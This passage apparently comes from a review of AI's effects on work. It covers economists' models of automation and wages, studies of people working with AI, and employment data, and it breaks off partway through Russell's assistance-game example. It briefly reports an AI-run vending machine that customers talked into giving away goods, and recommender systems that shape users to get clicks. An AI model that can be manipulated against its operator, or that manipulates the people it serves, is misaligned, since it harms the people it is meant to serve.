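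The economists call only new task creation "unambiguously pro-worker" because it has no losers. They admit that such cases are rare and that today's trainees will eventually face competition too. New work also doesn't always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, with distinct occupations such as warehouse picker. Pay was low because people could learn the work quickly, and the economists class it as closer to "more work" than to "new work". Their rule therefore holds partly by definition, because if new tasks count only when they demand scarce expertise, they will naturally raise the value of that expertise.

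### Expertise that is both wider and dearer

The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI, which requires a technology to expand what workers can do and also raise the price of their expertise. Expertise is valuable because it is scarce, so a technology that spreads it more widely should normally make it cheaper. Gans compares tools that level expertise with schools. When few people could read and write, those few did very well. Universal education ended their advantage, but nobody concluded that education was bad for workers.

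Rising demand can resolve the paradox. Spacecraft mechanics could become both more numerous and better paid if launches grew faster than the supply of mechanics. But Gans's comparison with schools shows that calling a tool "pro-worker" involves an unstated choice about which workers count. A tool that cuts the pay of 10,000 specialists and raises that of a million assistants is classed as "ambiguous", though many people would call it a clear improvement, especially if they cared most about the lowest paid.

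His other complaint is that nobody can classify a technology reliably before people use it. The economists' own examples support him. One example they classify as pro-worker is a chatbot that converts speech to text and back for couriers with hearing impairments in China, who must phone customers to get into their buildings. The chatbot helped these couriers overtake their colleagues in performance, but it created no new task. It enabled one group to do what another already did, which is how the economists define expertise-levelling. They also compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that coaches cleaners through their work orders, with the app Amazon uses to direct and fire delivery drivers. They guess that the technology differs little and attribute the difference to the employer's intention, which could change after the purchase.

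Gans prefers to start from a market failure, a cost that prices leave out, as the price of coal left out pollution. Acemoglu and colleagues identify one. When workers with rare knowledge earn more than they could elsewhere, managers can capture part of that premium by making them replaceable. A firm may then choose automation that lowers its total productivity if the shareholders' portion grows by more than the whole shrinks. This market failure is a clearer target for policy than the five categories, and the economists' nine proposals on laws and taxes are easier to defend where they address it.

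### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, worries more about who holds power once machines can do what people do than about any single firm. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues from three premises that researchers have pursued imitation ever since, and that this could leave most people with little influence and no way to regain it.

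**Human-like AI substitutes for workers.** If a machine copies what a person does in a task, the employer can replace the person with the machine. Brynjolfsson thinks people choose human-like AI too often because it is convenient. A professor who asks a student to copy a human ability knows that the task is possible, and a manager who puts a machine into an existing process can easily measure the savings.

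**Replacing workers weakens their bargaining power.** People who control something indispensable can insist on a share of the proceeds and a voice in decisions. For most of history, useful knowledge was held in human brains, which nobody else could own, and no one person knew enough to run even a medium-sized business, so power had to be spread among many people. Once a company has the knowledge in software, it can own, copy and concentrate it. A worker who leaves then takes much less away, so threatening to leave gives workers less leverage.

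**Workers' loss of power makes the outcome hard to reverse.** A fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but the recipients would depend on whoever controlled the machines and could do little if those people later changed the terms. Brynjolfsson gives free trade as an example. Economists proposed to maximise wealth through trade and compensate the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and reneged on the compensation.

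The second premise follows closely from the task model, since a worker whose task has a cheap machine substitute gains little bargaining power by refusing to work. The third has weaker support. Workers harmed by trade did not get their compensation, but they helped bring about the tariffs that followed, so they had evidently kept some political power. Retired people also draw public pensions even though they cannot strike. Votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners built up their claims while they worked, and Brynjolfsson expects concentrated wealth to weaken the vote as well.

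He adds that imitation wastes much of technology's potential. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job of his time, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from goods that did not exist at the time. But the example describes a society that automates its existing work and then stops inventing, which is not what today's AI laboratories intend.

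### One worker's automation, another's opening

In *The Turing Transformation* (Brookings, 2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb answer Brynjolfsson by arguing that AI that copies a human skill can help most workers if few of them have that skill. In their formal model, making the product requires two tasks, one that takes a rare skill and one that anybody can do.

In an illustrative example, three workers could each earn 0.6 outside the industry, and one of them has a rare skill. Without AI, a firm hires only her. She does both tasks, produces 1 and earns between 0.6 and 1. An AI system then takes over the skilled task, and all three workers can do the other. Dividing the work between people and machines makes coordination harder, which cuts output by 40 per cent, from 6 to 3.6. The AI costs 30 per cent of that, leaving 2.52. If all of this goes to wages, each worker earns 0.84. The two unskilled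 workers gain and the skilled one may lose, but the three together earn more than their previous maximum of 2.2.

If the skilled worker were the only one available, adopting the same system would leave her with 0.84 instead of as much as 1, which is the Turing Trap. The machine's effect therefore depends on how many people it enables to do the work. London's taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorising the city's streets. Phone maps reproduced that skill, and the drivers' wages fell. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. Navigation apps and digital dispatch have since let more than ten times that many people drive for Uber alone.

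Augmentation can also hurt some workers. Computers and the internet count as augmentation because they did things that people could not, yet they raised the pay of well-educated workers and reduced the number of middle-wage jobs. On this view, engineers should look for skills that are unusually well paid and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills.

The three economists call it an open question whether their examples will prove typical, and whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep the gains for themselves. A further weakness is that automating one task opens a job to more people only while machines cannot do the rest of it. Ride-hailing opened driving to millions because a car still needed a driver. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, and Acemoglu and colleagues concede that for ride-hailing drivers they could mean "the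 end of the road".

### The case for automating everything

Mechanize is a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI. Its founders want machines to take over all the work that people still do, and in *The future of AI is already written* they argue that full automation is inevitable and desirable (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025).

The founders base their case for inevitability on the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working on different continents, discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The Spanish and the Aztecs both had irrigation, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. The founders conclude that technologies appear once their preconditions are in place, regardless of who is working on them. Governments have restrained some technologies, including nuclear power, but mainly where a substitute was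 available. Governments failed to contain industrial machinery in the nineteenth century and strong encryption in the 1990s. The founders admit that human cloning is a real exception, but say its benefits would take decades to arrive.

The founders then compare two ways to clean a room. A person using a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be there, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of people. A thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The founders therefore argue that tools that assist people would be outcompeted by machines that replace them, in this job and almost every other. They see this as desirable because they expect it to bring material abundance, cures that greatly extend life and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

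The historical cases are better evidence about what gets invented than about how it gets used. They make it likely that somebody will build a robot able to clean any room, but a society that has the robot can still decide where to allow it, how to tax it and who owns it. The room-cleaning comparison is stronger because it identifies human time as a real limit on augmentation. But abundance reaches people only if they have an income or a claim on what the machines produce, and the essay does not explain how people without wages would get either. The essay also comes from a company with a commercial interest, and it ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi disputes the beliefs behind the company, in particular that AI able to do all human work is fairly distant and that speeding up its development will not make its problems harder.

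### Whether AI is too unreliable to act alone

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give a practical reason to doubt that full automation is near. They argue that a machine has to be almost flawless to work alone, but not to help a person. A spreadsheet that invented figures would be unacceptable, while a stethoscope helps a doctor without being infallible. AI learns from examples instead of following fixed rules, which in their view makes it more valuable than ordinary software as an aid to people but less trustworthy on its own. They give the example of an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations and stock live fish.

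This no longer works as a general rule in 2026. Driverless taxis make life-and-death decisions in traffic, and the economists themselves expect them to become safer than human drivers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra operates ordinary software directly. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported was far too long to check by hand, so independent mathematicians confirmed it with proof-checking programs.

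The proof also exposes a gap in the argument, because an AI system can fail on many attempts and still do the job if a quick, dependable check catches the failures. Mathematics has such a check, and much software has a partial one in automatic tests. But an error in a tax return or a legal contract may surface only years later, in an audit or a lawsuit, and somebody has to pay for it. Employers also compare machines with paid workers, who make mistakes too. A worker's task is therefore protected when errors have serious consequences, checking is slow or difficult, and the machine errs more often than the worker. Teaching and nursing may meet these conditions for longer than programming, but further progress in AI could remove any of them.

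Reliable agents need not end an occupation at once. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* points out that people write only a tiny fraction of the machine code that computers run, because programs called compilers generate the rest. Automating that work left plenty of software engineers employed, and they moved on to describing what the software should do. In the task model this is reinstatement, and it continues as long as people are better than machines at some of the new tasks.

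### When machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens when that condition fails. In its model, work consists of very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. An advancing frontier separates the tasks machines can do from those that still require people. The tasks complement one another, so output depends on having enough of all of them.

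Automation raises wages at first, because machines make the output of some tasks plentiful and human work becomes relatively scarce. As machines take over more tasks, people crowd into those that remain, and each extra worker adds less. Eventually labour is no longer scarce and earns the same return as capital. This happens when machines can do half of all tasks if the economy has equal amounts of capital and labour, and about 91 per cent if it has ten times as much capital. In one simulation with abundant capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent, even though some tasks can still be done only by people. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that wages won't later collapse.

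Saving can delay the fall in wages, since more machines per worker make labour scarce again. Wages then depend on whether capital accumulates fast enough to keep up with automation. If there are always enough tasks that only humans can do, wages can rise for ever. In the scenarios where machines can do everything within five or twenty years, output grows about ten times as fast as usual but wages collapse. In another scenario, a sudden burst of automation cuts wages, but they recover once capital has caught up.

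New tasks would not prevent the collapse in this model. The seemingly new occupation of writing instructions for AI systems consists of deciding on an aim, drafting text, reading the result and trying again, all of which people did before. If machines can do each of these small tasks, they can do any job that recombines them. The reinstatement effect then occurs only if a society chooses to reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh call such posts "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing.

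Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a gentler result for wages and a harsher one for workers' share of income. He assumes that machines can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. It still has other uses, so a person who does some work saves the computing power that a machine would have needed for it. Her wage settles at the value of that saving. Total output becomes

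Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the computing power available, H is the amount needed to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one more unit. In the simplest version of the model, in which machines do some of every kind of work, the labour share is H ÷ (Q + H).

Suppose that 100 workers each save 5 units of computing power, worth $10 a unit. Each earns $50, so together they earn $5,000. If machines supply another 500 units, output is $10,000 and workers receive half of it. If machines supply 49,500 units, output is $500,000 and workers still earn $5,000, or one per cent of it. Wages stay the same, but the labour share approaches zero as machines supply more units.

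Restrepo estimates the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the low end, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the capacity of today's machines, so computing power would have to grow by that factor before labour's share fell to half. Better algorithms would bring that point forward by reducing the computing power a machine needs to match a person, and they would also lower the wage.

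Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could form a zone without AI, produce as they used to and raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as efficiently as possible. The argument fails if the zone must compete with machines for land or energy. This result differs from Korinek and Suh's wage collapse mainly in its starting point. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, full automation also returns wages to the level they would have if machines could do nothing, but this is a collapse from the much higher wages paid while machines do some tasks and people are still needed for others. Workers in rich countries are in that position today, so Restrepo's proof does not guarantee their present wages.

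Some jobs might survive unchanged. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance. In Restrepo's account, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may work beside them, and people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. Restrepo calls this a possibility for much of today's work, although Fortune (2026) reported it as a prediction that most human work will escape automation because it isn't important enough. People would keep these supplementary jobs because so many workers were available that wages stayed below the cost of using a machine.

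How automation affects wages during the transition depends on what limits its pace. If the limit is computing power, machines take over tasks gradually as computing becomes cheaper, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of everyone who depended on that task, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a temporary premium.

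In either case most income goes to the owners of computing power. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute this income as a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource like land and share the returns. Both policies would require the owners to give up income to people whose work they no longer need, so Brynjolfsson's third premise applies. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, whereas in the world he describes a general strike would barely affect output.

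## What studies find when people work with AI

In 2026 people still do most work, increasingly with AI's help, and researchers can measure how well people and AI perform together and how employers respond. Experiments mostly find that people do better with AI than without it, though often worse than the AI alone. American payroll records show no mass displacement of workers, but employment among young people has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI.

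### Whether people and AI do better together

Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 60 of 100 cases correctly, a program working alone gets 90 right, and the doctor using the program gets 80. The program helps the doctor a lot, but it would get 10 more cases right on its own. An experiment that didn't test the program alone would show only the improvement from 60 to 80.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, most of which used older AI systems that classified or predicted things rather than generating text. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, enough to lift an average performer above about 74 per cent of those working unaided. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

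The losses came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. On these, the combination scored 0.27 standard deviations below the better partner working alone. On creation tasks, which involved open-ended work such as writing, it scored 0.19 above. Only 34 results concerned creation, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Combinations also tended to beat both partners when the person was the stronger one, and to fall short when the AI was. A likely reason is that someone less accurate than a program has trouble telling which of its answers to reject.

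The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. AI helped people most where it was stronger than they were, mainly in decision tasks. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job, which suggests that employers should divide the work rather than just have a person check everything the AI produces. The researchers warn that this is a correlation. Experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

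The 0.35 shortfall needs careful interpretation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the experiments varied enormously. The benchmark is also hard to beat, because the researchers identify the better partner after seeing the scores. When the person and the AI are closely matched, luck helps decide which scores higher, and the combination then has to beat a score partly due to luck. An employer has to choose between them before knowing which will do better. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take months or years to appear, so many of the experiments used models much weaker than those on sale in late 2026. Stronger models would probably help people more but also be harder for a combination to beat.

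Medicine has some of the widest performance gaps between AI and people working separately. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while a panel of 21 American and British generalists solved about 20 per cent. However, the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, as The Stack noted in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

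These scores measure the system and the doctors separately, so they don't show how often a doctor using the system would catch its mistakes or reject its correct diagnoses. The cases came from published records, so no one had to examine a patient or notice something the record had left out. A test of doctors and AI working together needs at least three groups: doctors alone, the AI alone, and doctors using the AI.

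In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either conventional references alone or those references plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 therefore helped the physicians little, if at all, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The model is now old and the physicians had no training in how to use it, so a similar trial today might find a larger benefit.

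These experiments give good support to Licklider's prediction that people would think better with computers than without them. They give less support to the idea that keeping a person in every decision makes the decision more accurate. Where the machine is clearly better, the case for involving a person has to depend on something other than accuracy, such as responsibility for the outcome or a patient's wish to deal with a human.

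### Who gains most, and what happens without the tool

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied how AI affects ordinary paid work. A software company gave its customer support agents an AI assistant that read each chat with a customer and suggested replies. Because the company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. Across 5,172 agents, access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average.

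Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality. The best and most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who had two months' experience and used the assistant performed about as well as agents who had more than six months' experience and worked without it. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked. Much of that knowledge came from the best agents, who gained little from the tool, and the assistant passed some of it on to the others. In the terms Acemoglu and colleagues use, it levelled expertise.

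The agents also seemed to learn from the assistant. During unexpected outages, those who had used it still resolved problems faster than they had before they got it. The benefit was greatest for agents who had followed its suggestions closely.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with a standard chatbot, with a tutoring version, or with their usual books and notes. The tutoring version gave teacher-designed hints and avoided giving away the answers. During practice, the standard chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. The students then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent lower, and those who had used the tutoring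 version scored about the same.

The tutor largely prevented the harm. Students did far better with it in practice but showed no measurable gain in the exam. Students who had used the standard chatbot did not realise that they had learned less, which is a reason for caution about surveys in which people assess their own learning. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users of its Claude models, and 68 per cent reported learning more with AI. People who delegated whole tasks reported this about as often as everyone else. The company acknowledges that skills could still be eroding.

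Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without AI.

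The doctors were all highly experienced, which makes a drop of six percentage points worrying. But the study did not assign patients at random, so part of the drop could reflect different patients or a heavier workload. Even the examinations with AI had a detection rate of only 25.3 per cent, below the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something else may have changed at the same time. A trial that randomly gave AI to some doctors and then took it away would be more convincing.

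The three studies differ in what people did while the tool was working. Support agents still had to read each customer's problem and judge the suggested reply before sending it, so they saw good answers to real problems all day. Many of the students asked the chatbot for the solution and skipped the reasoning that the exam later tested. The doctors may have searched the screen less carefully once a program was searching it too. If these differences explain the results, people who use a tool keep their skills when they continue to practise what they would need without it. None of the studies tested this directly.

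### How usage data separate automation from augmentation

Experiments show what AI can do for people, but not how people choose to use it. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on this in its Economic Index, which classifies samples of conversations with Claude. The March 2026 edition divides conversations into five types, grouped under two headings (Anthropic, 2026).

| Type | What the user does | Counted as |
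|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then sends back corrections or results | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for explanations | Augmentation |

PPC Land reported that augmentation made up 53 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the version for individual users, in February 2026, up from 52 per cent in November 2025. Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software relied more on automation, which Anthropic found in 77 per cent of their traffic in September 2025. That share had fallen sharply by February, partly because much of the traffic now came from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which splits programming into many small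 requests that the Index labels separately.

An even split between automation and augmentation on Claude.ai does not mean that AI helps as many workers as it replaces, because the labels describe how each exchange went and not who would have done the task otherwise. If a shopkeeper has Claude translate a sign that she would never have paid a translator for, the Index counts this as automation, though nobody has lost work. If an analyst works closely with Claude and finishes twice as many reports, the Index counts this as augmentation, but her employer may then need only half as many analysts if demand for reports doesn't grow. The conversation contains no information about that demand.

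In February, 42 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai were for personal use rather than paid work. A task can also change category because the software has changed. According to the June edition, the median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. A writer who switched from chat to Claude Code would appear to have moved towards automation, even if she still published the same posts under her own name.

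The June edition also compared what people expected from AI with how they used it. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job. Ten per cent of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60 per cent chance of losing theirs. The respondents used Claude regularly, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematical jobs, so people who use AI less or not at all may not share their confidence.

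### What has happened to jobs

Payroll records show most clearly which workers have been affected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed, by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

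Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. But among people aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the two exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had matched the growth in the other three, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

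This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and in highly exposed occupations this decline was no smaller than elsewhere. Base pay barely changed. A graduate who would once have become a junior programmer may therefore be working elsewhere or still looking for a job, and won't appear in any count of layoffs.

The economists then used the Economic Index to compare occupations by how people use Claude for their tasks. In occupations where automated use was more common, young people's employment had fallen. An increase of one standard deviation in automation went with about 10 per cent lower employment growth at ages 22 to 25, and the association weakened with age. Where people mostly used Claude to complement their own work, young people's employment showed no such decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better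 than average. These results fit the task model well, but the study compares whole occupations, and those with a lot of automated use may differ in other ways. For example, more of their work may follow written procedures, and a company can also move such work abroad or give it to ordinary software.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compares Danish workers who use chatbots with those who don't. It links a survey of 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours, and covers 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers. By the end of 2024, chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in any of these occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but only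 a small part of that gain reached their pay. Chatbots had also created new tasks for 8.4 per cent of workers, such as teachers who now had to check homework for signs of AI.

The Danish and American results do not necessarily conflict. Existing workers may keep their pay and hours while their employers stop hiring junior staff, and the American study also finds no general displacement. The Danish data end in 2024, before many companies used agents that could carry out long tasks on their own, and the American gap has widened since then. The two countries also have different labour laws and unions, so neither country's result can be used to predict the other's.

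Broader American figures suggest that the shortage of new jobs extends beyond the young. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the employment group RAISE US estimated in November that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if it had stayed on its 2005–19 growth path. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The missing workers were people companies had never hired. In industries that used AI widely, the entry-level share of vacancies was also 3 to 8 per cent lower than usual.

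The size of that gap depends heavily on which trend economists extend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Levanon, puts it at about 3 million. Levanon used a somewhat different group of office sectors and assumed that they would have kept growing by 1.9 per cent a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. Those were good years for office work. A longer baseline includes the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, and gives a lower expected number of jobs.

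Counts of layoffs produce much smaller numbers. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs found 208,000 job cuts that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only announced layoffs, so it leaves out hiring freezes and posts that nobody refilled. The bank's model, which tries to capture such effects, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

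Companies' stated reasons also change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. The number of people AI actually replaced can't have fallen that sharply over the summer. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and executives have their own reasons to mention AI or avoid it. Companies may also cut some jobs to pay for AI, even if AI doesn't take over the work. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that even where AI was not replacing jobs, the money for them was going to AI.

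That money pays for other jobs, at least for a while. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres employed 319,000 more people than expected from the industry's normal trend. This figure is not directly comparable with the layoffs, because it estimates growth above trend and the work ends when the buildings are finished. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become a construction electrician.

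Interviews with employers also point to reduced hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that used Claude. They described few layoffs but less recruitment, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and managers may be more willing to discuss vacancies they left open than people they dismissed.

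Anthropic has seen the same change in its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of agents grew. By August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff produced more code, sales and contracts per person, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they built tools to keep track of the agents. In the task model, supervising agents is a new task, and it requires judgement that juniors have had little time to develop. Hiring managers at the company now put more weight on judgement and autonomy.

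### AI, interest rates and hiring cycles

ChatGPT's effects on office employment are hard to measure because of when it was released. American interest rates had been rising since March 2022, which made expansion more expensive, and many companies had hired far more office staff during the pandemic than they turned out to need. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Companies could not have reorganised around a chatbot that quickly, so something else must have stopped the growth, though AI may have kept it from resuming. Output in those sectors went on rising with fewer workers, which could be the result of automation or of earlier overstaffing.

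*Canaries* tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives its estimates of how much employment at ages 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, with an approximate 95 per cent range.

| What the comparison allows for | Relative change, percentage points | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
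| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists accept that higher interest rates reduce employment generally, but see little evidence that they explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

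Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimate, and the range then includes zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is especially good at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, so controlling for education may remove part of the effect the economists want to measure. They also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which a slump confined to graduates would not explain.

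A general hiring freeze could produce some of the same pattern. In 2026, few companies were dismissing or recruiting people, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, calls a "low-hire, low-fire" job market. Such a freeze hurts young people most, because they have no job to keep. It would hurt them more in exposed occupations, where people more often start work at 22 or later after finishing a degree. However, the ADP data show a similar gap for 18- to 21-year-olds, though the sample is small and the figures fluctuate. National surveys show a smaller gap, and exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

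Comparing companies that adopt AI with companies that don't is an unreliable way to measure its effect on jobs, because companies choose whether to adopt. AI will appear to create jobs if fast-growing companies adopt it first, and to destroy them if struggling companies buy it to cut costs. A company can also stop recruiting because it expects better AI next year, before it has installed any.

The next recession may make it even harder to tell whether AI or the economy caused a layoff. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, falling sales will prompt the layoffs, and AI will let companies manage without the workers they cut. Most will probably blame the economy, and economists will learn how much AI contributed only by seeing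 which jobs come back when sales recover.

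## Designing AI to serve goals it is unsure of

Whether an AI system helps workers or replaces them depends largely on how employers use it. Some computer scientists have tried to make AI beneficial earlier, at the design stage. The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the research agenda attached to the 2015 open letter. That letter called for AI systems that do what people want, and the Asilomar clause on value alignment called for much the same. But Russell argues that people can seldom say completely what they want, so a safe machine has to work without a complete statement of its goal.

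### Whose objectives the machine pursues

Most AI research has followed what Russell calls the standard model, in which people specify an objective, such as winning at chess, and the machine looks for the actions most likely to achieve it. The better it does so, the more intelligent it is considered. Russell (2019) proposed instead that a machine is beneficial to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve "our objectives" rather than its own.

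A machine can meet its stated objective and still produce a result people don't want if the objective leaves something out. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a modern example. Programs that choose what to show people on social media are usually designed to get clicks, and one way to get more is to change users so that their clicking becomes more predictable, which people would not have chosen.

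Russell bases his alternative on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

An earlier version by Russell (2017) referred to "human values", while the later one refers to preferences. Preferences are easier to express mathematically because a ranking of outcomes is enough, but some of the strongest objections to his approach concern this narrowing from values to preferences.

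The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about its goal, is the unusual one. This uncertainty makes no difference if the machine can never learn more, since it can act on the average of the possible goals. It matters when people's behaviour can provide new evidence, because the machine may then do better by waiting, asking or watching.

### One round of an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea a mathematical form, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, who always receive the same reward:

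R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ (theta) describes the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ. Because the robot scores well only when the human does, it benefits from learning θ, and the human benefits from teaching θ to the robot.

In the paper's example, the human can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

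1. The human sees that θ is 0.52, and the robot does not.
2. The human acts. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two paperclips.
3. The robot sees what the human made and updates its estimate. If it assumes that she acted as she would alone, two paperclips mean that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average. One of each means that θ is 0.5.
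4. The robot acts on its estimate. At 0.75 it makes 90 paperclips, which are really worth 46.8. At 0.5 it makes 50 of each, worth 50.
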